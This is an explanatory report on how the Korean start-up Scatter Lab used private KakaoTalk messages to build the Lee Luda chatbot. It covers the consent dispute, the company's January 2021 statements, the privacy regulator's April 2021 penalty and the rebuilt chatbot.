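# How Scatter Lab explained its use of private KakaoTalk messages to build the chatbot Lee Luda

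## The two apps, the consent wording and how Luda used the messages (to December 2020)

Lee Luda, often spelled Iruda, was a Korean-language chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it in December 2020 and suspended it the following month. The company built Luda from billions of private messages sent on KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, which is run by a separate company, Kakao. Scatter Lab obtained the messages through two of its own apps, Text At and Science of Love, whose users uploaded their chats to find out how another person felt about them.

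In January 2021 people reported real names and addresses in Luda's replies. A dispute followed over whether the app users had agreed to this use of their chats, whether the company had removed details that identified people, and why real conversations were on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Scatter Lab and its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, gave an explanation on each point. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), ruled on the case in April 2021, and a court gave judgment in June 2025. Much of the argument depends on facts from before the launch, namely what the app users saw when they signed in and what the software did with their sentences.

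### From a student project to Science of Love

Kim Jong-yoon founded Scatter Lab in 2011, after studying business and sociology at Yonsei University. The idea came from his time as a student, when, according to the start-up news site beSUCCESS, he wanted to know how a particular girl felt about him and thought their messages would give him clearer signals than meeting her would. He started work on an algorithm to analyze the messages. The team received a government grant while still deciding whether to take jobs at large conglomerates instead.

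The analysis model took two years to develop, according to *TextAt* (2015), a student profile of the company from Singapore Management University. Text At came out in 2013. Users answered a few background questions and uploaded a thread of messages from KakaoTalk or Line, another messaging app. They got graphs and a report on their relationship with the other person, and could pay for a more thorough report. By 2015 the team had analysed 1.2 billion messages.

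That year Scatter Lab also launched Ginger, an app that read couples' chats on the messenger Between and sent them prompts, for instance when negative expressions increased. Kim told beSUCCESS that Ginger was inspired by *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an artificial intelligence. The film is much closer to Luda than to Ginger, so some interest in an artificial companion seems to predate Luda by about five years.

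Science of Love followed in 2016 and offered much the same service as Text At. Users exported a conversation using KakaoTalk's backup function, submitted it and paid about $4.50 for an analysis. The app calculated how quickly each person replied and how often each wrote first, looked at their phrases and emojis, and estimated whether the other person had romantic feelings. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim Bo-eun, The Korea Times, 2021) reports 2.3 million downloads in South Korea.

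This kind of analysis needs both sides of a conversation, since measuring how fast someone replies requires that person's replies. Every upload therefore included messages from a second person, who may never have used either app or heard of the upload. Kim Bo-eun reported that Scatter Lab did not get that person's consent. A sign-in procedure probably could not have obtained it, because only the uploader signed in. About half the people whose messages the company held were never shown the consent wording.

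### The sign-in and "new service development"

Both apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" (신규 서비스 개발) among the purposes for which Scatter Lab could use personal information. According to Park (2021), *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, the company treated logging in as agreement to these policies, and so regarded its users as having agreed to the use of their KakaoTalk conversations in developing and running Luda. The Future of Privacy Forum's English summary, *South Korea*, places the clause in the terms for logging in, but the user takes the same step either way. Neither app asked for proof of age.

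Press accounts differ on whether users received any notice. Kim Bo-eun wrote that the company notified users that it would use their data but gave them no choice. Choi's January 2021 Asia Economy report, *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, gave the policy's wording as "collected information will be used for new service development" and added that no notification about data use appeared when people used the service. Both accounts can be true if the only notice was the policy text, which users could read at sign-in but probably skipped, and nothing more appeared when they uploaded a chat. On either account, users could not get the relationship report without also letting the company use their messages to develop new services.

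The phrase "new service development" is very broad. It does not mention a chatbot, the training of a language model, or the possibility that a stranger might read a sentence from the chat. A user of Science of Love could reasonably have taken it to mean a better relationship report or another dating app. *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a client note from Shin & Kim, the law firm where Park is a partner, also criticises Scatter Lab for specifying only "new service development". Scatter Lab later maintained that it had obtained consent but apologised for the lack of specific notice, and the Commission found the consent invalid.

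### How Luda chose its replies

Scatter Lab used the messages in two ways. It trained a model on a very large set of sentences, the training corpus. It also stored a much smaller set, the response database, which supplied Luda's replies. The difference matters for nearly everything the company later said about names and addresses.

Yoon (2023) describes the design in *이루다 Overview*, a set of slides from a language-processing laboratory at Hanyang University. The model was Dialogue-BERT, Scatter Lab's version of a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018. Such a model learns by predicting words that the developers have hidden in a text. The 2020 version also learned to tell whether sentences were in their original order. Scatter Lab trained it only on chat, having found that this worked better for small talk than other training text, and marked where one speaker stopped and the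 other began. The company had a second reason to need both halves of each conversation, because the model was learning which answer tends to follow which remark. Between 2019 and 2020, the training data grew from 32 to 400 gigabytes and the model from 100 million to 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The amount of conversation it could take into account doubled from five turns to ten.

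Park reports that the Commission counted about 9.4 billion sentences from about 600,000 users in the training corpus. That is an average of about 15,700 sentences per user. This type of model reads and scores text but does not write it, so Scatter Lab took Luda's replies from the response database, which held about 100 million KakaoTalk sentences written by women in their twenties, which suited the persona. In Yoon's account, Luda handled each incoming message roughly as follows:

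1. The model converted the recent turns of the chat into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. The program retrieved a shortlist of sentences from the response database by closeness of meaning. The measure was cosine similarity: for two vectors u and v it equals u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and it approaches 1 as they come to point in the same direction.
3. A further model scored each sentence on the shortlist as a reply to the conversation so far. Scatter Lab had tuned this model on examples labelled for how sensible and how specific a reply was.
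4. The program sent the sentence with the highest score to the user.

None of these steps rewrites anything. Park describes the outcome in the same way: Luda selected one of the sentences in the database.

Suppose, for example, that a 24-year-old woman once wrote to a man she liked, "I'm at the tteokbokki place by Hapjeong Station with Minji", and later uploaded the chat to Science of Love to learn what he felt. Her sentence goes into the response database with Minji's name still in it. In December 2020 a teenager asks Luda what it is doing. The program retrieves "Just lying in bed", "Studying, so bored" and the sentence about Hapjeong Station, and scores them 0.62, 0.71 and 0.88. It sends the highest-scoring sentence to the teenager word for word. Minji took no part in the original chat or the upload, and the teenager cannot tell whether she is a real person or a detail of Luda's invented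 life.

To keep her name out of the reply, Scatter Lab would have had to remove it before storing the sentence or block the sentence before the chatbot sent it. The company did clean the database in other ways. Yoon lists removing duplicates, low-quality replies and replies that clashed with the persona, but leaves de-identification, which means removing or masking details that point to a person, outside the scope of the slides. The scoring may even have slightly favored replies with personal details, since a reply that mentions a place and a friend can look more specific than "me too".

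The response database held 100 million sentences and the training corpus 9.4 billion, so about 99% of the sentences could influence which reply Luda chose but could not appear as a reply. Messages from a man or a 50-year-old woman were in that 99%, although a younger woman's messages might still mention either of them by name. A statement about how carefully the company cleaned one of the two datasets may therefore not be true of the other.

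### Ten billion or 9.4 billion

Accounts of the case give the size of the data as either 10 billion or 9.4 billion. The larger figure is Scatter Lab's own and predates Luda. It appears in the title of a talk at the programming conference PyCon Korea by Kim Jun-seong (2019), *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기* ("Making a smart everyday-conversation AI with 10 billion items of KakaoTalk data"). The company kept using the number in its publicity, and newspapers repeated it when the dispute broke out. The 9.4 billion figure comes from the Commission's investigation and counts the sentences Scatter Lab used to train Luda's model. The gap could be due to rounding or to a training set somewhat smaller than the whole collection, but the published accounts don't establish which is correct.

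The units have caused more confusion than the numbers. The Korean talk title uses "items" and Park counts sentences, but Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports 9.4 billion "conversations", and the South China Morning Post reports 10 billion. Either figure would mean more than 15,000 separate conversations for each of the 600,000 users, so the right unit must be sentences, or short messages.

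The date of the PyCon talk also has some bearing on consent. More than a year before the launch, anyone who followed Korean software conferences could have learned that KakaoTalk messages were going into a conversational AI. But users of a dating app were unlikely to follow such conferences, and many of them said in January 2021 that they had not known about the practice.

### The launch

According to Park, Scatter Lab used the messages from the two apps to develop and run a chatbot for Facebook users from February 2020. Before the public release, it ran a pilot of about six months with some 2,000 people, Kim Jong-yoon later told Chea (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021). The company used the pilot partly to collect biased and violent keywords, which it then barred Luda from using.

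Luda opened to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. By early January it had more than 320,000 users, about 210,000 of them active on a given day, and Choi reported that 85% were teenagers and another 12% were in their twenties. Choi also reported 70 million "conversations" so far. That is over 200 per user in about two weeks, so the figure probably counts single messages here too. If at least a third of those messages were Luda's, the program had already drawn on the response database more than 20 million times. Yonhap reported more than 750,000 users within three weeks of the launch, and Kim Jong-yoon later gave a total of 820,000.

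## The January 2021 explanations and apologies

Scatter Lab defended its use of the messages in statements between 8 and 15 January 2021, and made some concessions in most of them. The first, on 8 January, was about offensive talk. Kim Jong-yoon wrote on the development team's blog that keyword filters could not stop every inappropriate conversation and that Luda would improve with training, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). The newspaper added that the company had already denied any leak of personal information, and that some people were asking how it had obtained 10 billion KakaoTalk messages.

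### Names, account numbers and a pet name

By 10 January users of Science of Love were protesting that their chats had leaked. Choi wrote that real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had reportedly been exposed. A day later Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, added detailed addresses to the list. Bu also wrote that some people said Luda answered in a similar tone when they told it a former lover's pet name.

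Both reporters attributed these accounts to users, and neither traced a reply back to an original chat. Still, a program that sent stored sentences unaltered would be expected to produce names and addresses. The pet-name story is harder to judge. An unusual pet name in an incoming message could have steered the search towards stored sentences containing that name, and so towards the former partner's own words. The response database held only sentences written by women in their twenties, so this could have happened only if the partner was one of them. But couples write to each other in much the same way, and with 100 million sentences to choose from, Luda would fairly often have sounded like someone's former partner by chance.

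Scatter Lab answered on 10 January that it had de-identified all the training data. It also apologised: "We failed to specifically notify users about the use of data for new services." It offered to delete the data of anyone who objected, and planned to add a notice and a confirmation step before analysing chats in future.

### The statement of 11 January

Scatter Lab gave a fuller answer the next afternoon. A company official told reporters at the office that the statement was late because outside lawyers had been reviewing it, according to Hwang in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*. In the statement, the company announced that it would suspend Luda. Choi and Hong (2021) date the suspension itself to 12 January in *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Case and Its Implications*.

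Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* quotes the statement at length in English. Scatter Lab apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks. It said it had used data "within the scope of the privacy policy agreed upon in advance" but deeply regretted not explaining this clearly enough to Science of Love users. VICE's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning To Talk Like a Racist Asshole* also describes an apology for both the remarks and a "lack of communication" about customer data. Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* therefore wrongly calls the 13 January statement the first official apology. That statement added an admission about GitHub.

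In its 11 January statement, the company also said it had removed users' nicknames, names and email addresses from the data, along with all digits and all English text, because English text could be part of an email address. It concluded that no identifying information had leaked.

Deleting every digit removes a phone number or a bank account number completely. If the reports of account numbers were accurate, Scatter Lab either did not apply this step to the whole response database or applied it badly. Part of an address would remain even if every digit were deleted, because Korean addresses give the city, district and neighbourhood in words and use digits mainly for the building and the flat. "Mapo-gu Hapjeong-dong 123-4" becomes "Mapo-gu Hapjeong-dong", which still shows roughly where someone lives.

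The company's explanation was weakest on names. It referred to *users'* names, which may mean the details attached to an account or to the sender of each message. A friend mentioned in a message is not a user, and the software can remove her name only if it recognises it in running text. By 12 January Scatter Lab had conceded that its software could not always do this. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, the company explained that its filtering algorithms erased real names but missed some "depending on the context". Choi and Hong list a headline from the same days reporting the company's apology for names left in the data despite de-identification.

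This is a believable explanation of how names got through. Many Korean given names are also ordinary words. *Haneul* is a name and also means "sky", so a filter has to distinguish whether "Haneul is pretty today" is about a friend or the weather. Park considers it very difficult in practice to find and remove all the personal information in free text. The database was also so large that small error rates mattered. If one sentence in a hundred contained a name and the filter caught 99% of them, 10,000 sentences with names would still have been available as replies.

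The explanation is less convincing as a defence, because a company that knew its filter was imperfect could have limited Luda to sentences that many different people had written, such as "Just lying in bed", and accepted a duller chatbot. Scatter Lab also continued to maintain that all the training data was unidentifiable. The Commission later found that the company had not deleted or encrypted any names, phone numbers or addresses when it trained the model. In June 2025 a court rejected the argument that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

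The company and its users also seem to have judged anonymity differently. In the same statement, Scatter Lab promised to deal with content that "may appear sensitive, even if it is unidentifiable information". This suggests that it was considering whether a stranger could identify the writer of a sentence. Users worried that people who knew them would recognise them, and a first name and a neighbourhood may be enough for a former boyfriend or a classmate to do so.

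### "No legal issue"

Cho reported on 13 January that Scatter Lab stood by its earlier position on consent, that there was "no legal issue" with how it had obtained the conversations. Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*, reported the company's 11 January statement as a claim to have complied with privacy *law*, whereas the text that Bu quoted refers to the privacy *policy*. These claims differ because a company can fully follow its own policy and still break the law if the law requires more than the policy provides.

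According to Bu, users objected that they had never expected this use and that the company had told them only that the data would go into test analysis and the development of new services. On 12 January one of them petitioned the Blue House, the president's office, to have the data destroyed and the service closed. The petitioner accused Scatter Lab of taking the chats outside Science of Love without notice or consent and of failing to mask personal details, Bu reported in *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*. The petitioner also raised a complaint that removing names would not have resolved, which was that some men were using Luda for sexual harassment when it had been trained on couples' private messages.

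Four civic groups made a more technical objection on 13 January. Science of Love had used the phrase "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy" instead of properly asking for consent. *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, by Choi Seok-jin, reports that the groups believed this broke the Privacy Act, which requires separate consent to each item. They asked the Commission for a thorough investigation and strict punishment. A few weeks later, Hyiu, the policy activist at one of the four groups, the Progress Network Center, took a milder view. She told Kim Bo-eun that technology firms did not seem to have intended to mishandle data, and she blamed missing rules and guidelines and companies' lack of awareness.

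The objection about users' chat partners, who had accepted no policy, is the hardest to answer. The company's statements, as the newspapers quoted them, deal only with users. Even if a court had accepted "new service development" as a valid purpose, Scatter Lab would have needed another legal basis for using the partners' half of the messages.

Scatter Lab apologised for not telling users clearly what it would do with their chats, but maintained that they had agreed to it. These positions are consistent only if consent doesn't require clear notice. Critics thought it did, since people cannot agree to something they don't know about. Kim Jin-hae, a spokesman for the Commission, leaned towards the critics' view when he announced the investigation. He said chatbot developers should make sure they have consent from the individual users whose conversations they might use for training, Lee reported.

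By this point the main focus of news coverage had shifted from offensive talk to data. Choi and Hong sorted 849 news articles by topic. Of the 340 from 8 to 12 January, 112 were mainly about the collection of the chats or the leak of personal details. Of the 256 from the next three days, 140 were about the fate of the model and the data.

### The conversations on GitHub

At about 11 p.m. on 13 January, the day investigators visited its office, Scatter Lab published another apology with background material. In them, the company admitted that code it had shared on GitHub included an internal test sample of real conversations. Cho gives the size as 100 sessions, or about 1,700 sentences. The company said it had used an automatic filter to de-identify real names, but the filter had missed some. It said, "We were not careful in managing data," and set the GitHub page to private.

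In its more detailed account from April, the Commission counted 1,431 sentences. They contained 22 first names without surnames and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether the two speakers were friends or lovers. Park and Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, report these figures and say the sample was public from October 2019 to January 2021. Neither explains why the Commission counted fewer sentences than the company, but Scatter Lab's figure was approximate, and the two may have divided messages into sentences differently.

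Accounts also conflict on how precise the places were. Park and Jo both report that they were at the level of *gu* (city district) and *dong* (a neighbourhood within it). The Future of Privacy Forum wrote "excluding districts and neighborhoods" in its English summary, which would leave only vaguer places such as cities. The Korean version is almost certainly right. Park mentions that the names came without surnames just before mentioning districts and neighbourhoods, so a translator could easily have applied "without" to both. The difference matters because a neighbourhood in Seoul typically has some 20,000 residents, while the city has more than nine million. A neighbour or colleague might well recognise someone from a first name, gender, neighbourhood and relationship, even though a stranger could not identify most people that way.

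The Commission found a breach of Article 28-2(2) of the Privacy Act. Article 28-2 lets a company use pseudonymised information, which is personal data altered so that it no longer identifies anyone without additional information, without consent for certain purposes, including scientific research. Under paragraph 2, however, a company that provides such data to others "shall not include information that may be used to identify a certain individual". The Commission reasoned that Scatter Lab had provided pseudonymised information to an unlimited number of people and had left identifying details in it. It therefore gave the company some credit for processing the sample, but none for the training corpus.

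The sample also gives a rough idea of how well the filter worked. After automatic removal of names, 22 remained in 1,431 sentences, or about one in every 65. If the same filter worked equally well on the response database, about 1.5 million of its 100 million sentences still contained a first name. This is only a guess, because Scatter Lab chose the sample for testing and it may not be typical. But the estimate fits the users' reports better than the assurance of 11 January.

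When the company gave that assurance, the sample had been on GitHub for about 15 months. Making the page private stopped new downloads but did not remove copies that other people had already made. A faulty filter might explain the 22 names, but it does not explain why somebody at Scatter Lab put private conversations into a public code release when invented dialogue would have been enough to demonstrate the code.

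The press also reported that Luda's developers had shared couples' KakaoTalk conversations among themselves, according to a headline from 8 to 12 January listed by Choi and Hong. The newspapers' quotations from the company's statements of 11, 13 and 15 January include no direct reply to this. On 13 January the company did promise security training, a permanent data protection system involving outside experts, and a fact-finding committee to look into all the disputed matters. *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (Chae, 2021) quotes a similar promise from an email. If the report was true, de-identifying the data for Luda would not have addressed the problem, because employees with access to the original uploads could read them with the names intact.

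### Single sentences and vectors

On 15 January Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy both the response database and the model once the official investigation was over. It said it was responding to users' anxiety, but still denied any danger. *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (The Korea Times, 2021) quotes a company statement saying that the database consisted of "independent, separate sentences" and that the algorithms learned only patterns of dialogue. The company also argued that there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak because the AI stored data as vectors, according to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

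Storing sentences individually gives some protection, because someone who receives one line of a chat cannot read the rest or combine a name in one message with an address in another. But it does not protect a sentence that contains both, like the one about Minji at Hapjeong Station.

The argument about vectors does not hold for the response database, because Luda used vectors only to find candidate replies. To send those replies, the program must also have kept the text of each sentence, including names.

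The claim is more reasonable for the trained model, but still too strong, because some models can reproduce parts of their training text from their parameters alone. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a passage from a book and measured how likely they were to continue it exactly. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

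Luda's model was probably much safer than that, because it scored sentences rather than writing them, and a private message may appear only once in training data, whereas famous books appear many times. An attacker with a copy of the model could have masked the name in a half-remembered sentence and checked which name the model scored as most likely, but Facebook users had no such access. Scatter Lab did publish some AI models on GitHub with the sample, but the accounts of the Commission's decision do not establish whether any of them was Luda's. "Low risk" would have been a fair description of the model, and the leaks that users reported could have come from the response database alone.

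### Deletion on request or destruction

Users wanted Scatter Lab to destroy all the KakaoTalk data. On 13 January the company offered to delete the information of users who asked and to keep it out of Luda's database in future, though Cho noted that it did not explain how to make a request. Two days later it said it would destroy what it had built from the messages, but it would keep the original collection from Science of Love and Text At and delete a user's data only on request. Koo adds that "this data" would not go into future conversation models, though it is unclear whether this means the whole collection or only the data of users who objected.

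Scatter Lab's offer to delete data on request was no use to chat partners who did not know the company held their messages. The offer is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the database held anonymous, unconnected sentences. To remove one user's sentences, the company would have needed a record of which ones were hers, and with such a record they were not anonymous to the company. Without one, it could delete her original upload but would have had to rebuild the database to be sure her words were gone. Destroying the whole database removed the need to identify any one user's sentences.

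The petitioner of 12 January wanted the data deleted, but the database was also the best evidence of how Scatter Lab had used it. Later that month, users preparing a lawsuit asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to order the company to preserve the database, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

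## The regulator's decision of April 2021

The Commission opened its inquiry on 12 January, the day after Scatter Lab announced it would suspend Luda. It asked industry, lawyers, academics and civic groups for their views, and decided the case at a plenary meeting on 28 April 2021. It found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act (the Privacy Act), issued corrective orders and told Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. According to Jo, this was South Korea's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

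### The sums and the eight violations

The total consisted of a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. In Korean law, a surcharge (*gwajinggeum*) is meant to take away what a company gained from a serious violation, and its ceiling generally depends on turnover. An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) punishes failure to perform a specific duty, such as deleting data on time, and the law caps it at a fixed amount. Neither is a criminal penalty. Yonhap and Jo both report the two sums but don't say which violations each one covered.

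Jo describes the violations service by service. They come to eight if the lack of clear notice counts as one.

In Text At and Science of Love, Scatter Lab:

1. collected personal information from children under 14 without a guardian's consent;
2. processed information about people's sexual lives without separate consent;
3. kept the personal information of users who had closed their accounts;
4. neither destroyed nor separately stored the information of users who had been inactive for over a year;
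5. failed to inform users clearly and obtain their clear consent.

In developing and running Luda, it:

6. collected personal information from children under 14 without a guardian's consent;
7. used KakaoTalk sentences for training and for replies, beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

On GitHub, it:

8. published pseudonymised information that still contained details usable to identify people.

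The public argument in January was mostly about the fifth, seventh and eighth of these violations. Scatter Lab offered at the time to delete the data of anyone who asked, but the Commission found that it had not even destroyed the data of people who had already left. Some of their messages may therefore have gone into Luda, although the published findings give no number.

Yonhap puts the number of children at 48,000 for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Luda. These add up to 207,000, but a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. The 39,000 were presumably children who chatted with Luda on Facebook, so that part of the finding concerns data other than the KakaoTalk messages. None of the figures would include a 13-year-old whose friend uploaded their chat, because that child did not have an account.

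The finding on sexual life follows fairly directly from what the apps did. The Privacy Act treats information about people's sex lives as sensitive and requires a company to ask for separate consent for it. Science of Love invited people to upload conversations with their lovers, so it was bound to receive such information, and a single login could not count as separate consent.

### The reasoning on consent

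Scatter Lab argued that users had accepted "new service development" by logging in. Luda was literally a new service, but the Commission rejected the argument because of both the login and the wording.

The regulator held that signing in to Text At or Science of Love did not by itself count as consent to the use of personal data for a service like Luda. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a lack of "explicit consent".

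Park reports that the Commission found it hard to accept that users had agreed to a new service in which other people might see what they had written. It also found that the phrase alone would not have led users to expect their chats to be used to develop and run Luda.

The Commission reasoned that people who cannot foresee a use of their information cannot decide whether to allow it. This restricts their right to control that information and exposes them to harm they could not have predicted. Since users' consent did not extend to Luda, the Commission concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

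Scatter Lab would have needed to fix both the login and the wording, since the two objections were independent. A tick-box next to "new service development" would have dealt with the login, but users still could not have guessed what the new service was. Describing Luda fully in a policy that nobody had to open would have explained the service without resolving the objection to the login. The company's January apology for not notifying users specifically had addressed only what users were told.

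The point about other people seeing the messages applies much more to the response database than to the training corpus, since most of the corpus could never appear as replies. Yet the Commission found that both training and running Luda exceeded the original purpose. For most of the 600,000 users, the decision therefore depends on whether they could have foreseen the use, even if no stranger could have read their messages. This part of the case has the widest application. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as South Korea's first on whether using personal information as AI training data falls outside the original purpose of collection. They expect it to be relevant abroad because privacy laws around the world similarly restrict companies to the original purpose.

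### Chat partners

Park, Jo and the Future of Privacy Forum report no ruling, in their accounts of the decision, on the people whom users were talking to in the uploaded chats. The regulator's reasoning on consent concerns what users agreed to and could foresee.

The Commission may not have needed to go further, because once the uploader's consent was found invalid, Scatter Lab had no valid consent for either half of the conversation. But this leaves open whether an uploader who had agreed to an accurate description of Luda on the sign-in screen could also have consented on behalf of the man she was writing to. That seems doubtful, particularly for messages about their sex life, which are as much about him as about her.

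The rules on stored data that Scatter Lab broke have a similar gap. They protect people who close an account or stop using it, but a chat partner had no account. A company that corrected only the violations listed in the decision could have rewritten its consent form, deleted old accounts on time and still held messages from a very large number of people whom it had never asked for consent.

### The finding on names and the claim of de-identification

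The Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on the 9.4 billion sentences without taking any measures to delete or encrypt the names, mobile phone numbers and addresses in them. In January the company had claimed that it de-identified all the training data, partly by removing every digit. Taken at face value, these statements about the same data cannot both be right, because text without digits contains no ordinary phone numbers.

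Two explanations would partly reconcile Scatter Lab's January description with the Commission's findings. The company may have removed the account details attached to each upload, such as the user's name and email address, and called that de-identification, while the Commission looked at what people had written in their messages. This would explain the names but not the phone numbers. Or the company may have cleaned the data only when it built the response database, and trained the model on the raw text. That seems more likely, because the company did have a filter and had used it on the GitHub sample. In that case, the January description may have been roughly true of the replies, but it was wrong about the training data.

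Park and Shin & Kim both report that the Commission also objected to Scatter Lab sharing the chats in the response database without pseudonymising them. Scatter Lab may still have cleaned the chats to some extent, since a filter that removes phone numbers but leaves a name and place, such as Minji at Hapjeong Station, might well fall short of pseudonymisation. Jo lists no separate violation for the response database, so the Commission probably dealt with it under the finding that Scatter Lab had used the chats beyond their original purpose.

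### The research exemption

Pseudonymisation mattered so much because the exemption in Article 28-2 for purposes such as scientific research could have made the argument about consent unnecessary. Shin & Kim take the exemption to cover pseudonymising data to develop new services. On that view, "new service development" was too vague for a consent clause but could justify using data without consent if the company had properly masked the data first.

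Scatter Lab did not meet that condition for training because it had not pseudonymised the corpus. The exemption therefore could not apply, whether or not building a commercial chatbot counts as scientific research. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), a paper comparing national approaches to AI law, describes the decision as requiring pseudonymisation for training a chatbot. If that is right, the Commission left companies a lawful way to train on old chats without going back to their users, as long as they removed whatever identified people. The summaries by Park and Jo do not report a ruling on whether Luda's training would otherwise have qualified as research.

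Running the service is much harder to fit into the exemption than developing the chatbot, which can plausibly be called research. Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised the response database to the required standard either. But even a well-masked database would have raised a further problem, because Scatter Lab used it to entertain the public, for example by sending somebody's sentence to a teenager who had asked what Luda was doing.

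Article 28-2(2), which Scatter Lab broke by leaving identifying details in the GitHub sample, would have been another obstacle. Luda's replies went to far more people than the sample did, more than 750,000 users. If 22 first names and 34 neighbourhoods were enough for a violation on GitHub, similar details in Luda's replies would presumably have been enough too. However, the reported findings apply the rule only to GitHub, and the Commission did not need to apply it to replies drawn from data that it did not regard as pseudonymised.

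### The experts, the industry and the size of the penalty

The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said of the case that "even the experts did not agree" and described the debate as more intense than ever before, in remarks that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in English. He did not specify what the experts disagreed about, but it may have been mainly training and the research exemption, since the sign-in wording was fairly easy to fault. He concluded that companies may not "indiscriminately" use information from one service for another without clearly informing people and getting their explicit consent. That sounds stricter than the reading in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, though "indiscriminately" perhaps allows the use of data that a company has masked.

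Two weeks after the decision, Shin & Kim wrote that tension was rising in the industry and predicted that this was only the beginning of regulation of unstructured data, which includes text, speech, images and other material without a fixed format. A program can remove phone numbers from a customer table by deleting their column, but in a chat, a number, name or address can appear anywhere and may be misspelt or incomplete.

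Park writes that companies collecting data often don't know what they will later build with it, and that by the time they do, going back to every user for consent is hard. So they write a broad consent clause at the start, which may be worthless after the Luda decision. They can instead pseudonymise the data, but they risk missing identifying details in free text. Park suggests that the law should not punish a company that misses some of these details without intent or gross negligence, but concedes that companies would still struggle to judge how much masking was enough.

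Park and his firm were right that official guidance was missing, though they had a professional interest in the problem because they advise companies that use data. The Commission's guideline of April 2022 on pseudonymised information covered only structured data, according to the law firm Hwawoo (2024). Criteria for unstructured data, including records of conversations, followed in February 2024, as Shin & Kim reported at the time. Companies therefore had no official standard for masking chats for almost three years after the Luda decision.

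Leniency towards honest mistakes would be reasonable for the 22 names that Scatter Lab's filter missed on GitHub, but not for the training corpus, from which the Commission found the company had not tried to remove names.

The Commission promised companies practical help, including on-site consultations. Koo reports in *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident* that on 31 May it published a self-checklist to take AI developers through their main duties step by step.

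The civic groups that complained in January had wanted strict punishment and "realistic and clear legal norms" rather than self-inspection, arguing that ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill, Asia Economy reported. The penalty was light for the scale of the case. It was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, and Scatter Lab could have covered it by selling some 20,600 relationship reports at $4.50 each. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) puts penalties under the Privacy Act in 2021 at 9.1 billion won, of which this was only about 1%. Destroying the response database and the model, as the company had promised in January, probably cost it more than the penalty.

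Scatter Lab responded in a press release late on 28 April. It said it felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility" as an AI company to process personal information properly, and that it would carry out the corrective orders and follow the law and industry guidelines. According to Yonhap, the company also said it was working to restrict its services for children under 14 and upgrading its protection of personal data.

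Scatter Lab's tone was quite different from January, when it said there was "no legal issue" with how it obtained the conversations. In the passages that Yonhap and the Future of Privacy Forum quote, the company neither repeated nor withdrew that claim. It accepted the orders without saying whether it now agreed that its users had never consented to the use of their messages for Luda.

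## The rebuilt chatbot, the users' lawsuit and the law since (2021 to 2026)

In August 2021, just over three months after the Commission's decision, Scatter Lab was rebuilding Luda. Kim Jong-yoon told Chea that the company had updated the terms of Science of Love and was "getting consent from users all over again" to collect and use their conversations. The company also said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected in developing Luda.

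### Kim's account of August 2021

Kim's plainest admission of failure was about offensive talk. He said the list of banned words from the pilot was insufficient because far more people went on to use Luda. When Chea raised the criticism that the company had used personal information illegally, Kim described its new procedures but did not say whether the criticism was fair.

Chea also asked whether the old Luda had said exactly what was in its database. Kim didn't answer directly, but said the company had de-identified the information "very strictly" and had removed all letters and numbers, so that Luda could not leak IDs, passwords, bank accounts, phone numbers or addresses. "Letters" presumably means English letters, as in the statement of 11 January, because removing Korean letters as well would have left no text. His list doesn't include names, which the company had already admitted its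 filter sometimes missed. His answer also conflicts with the Commission's finding on the training corpus, unless he meant only the response database.

Kim also disputed the evidence from users. He said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". In Korean, "mosaic" usually means blurring part of an image, so some of these screenshots may have been genuine replies with a detail hidden. Blurring a stranger's name before posting a reply is a sensible precaution and does not make the reply fake. The 20 screenshots also could not show how often Luda gave out personal details, since it had sent millions of replies and most users would not have posted theirs.

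He added that the company had not been "allowed to make a clear explanation at the time", because one misunderstanding followed another. He did not say who or what had prevented this, and Scatter Lab had answered its critics on five days between 8 and 15 January.

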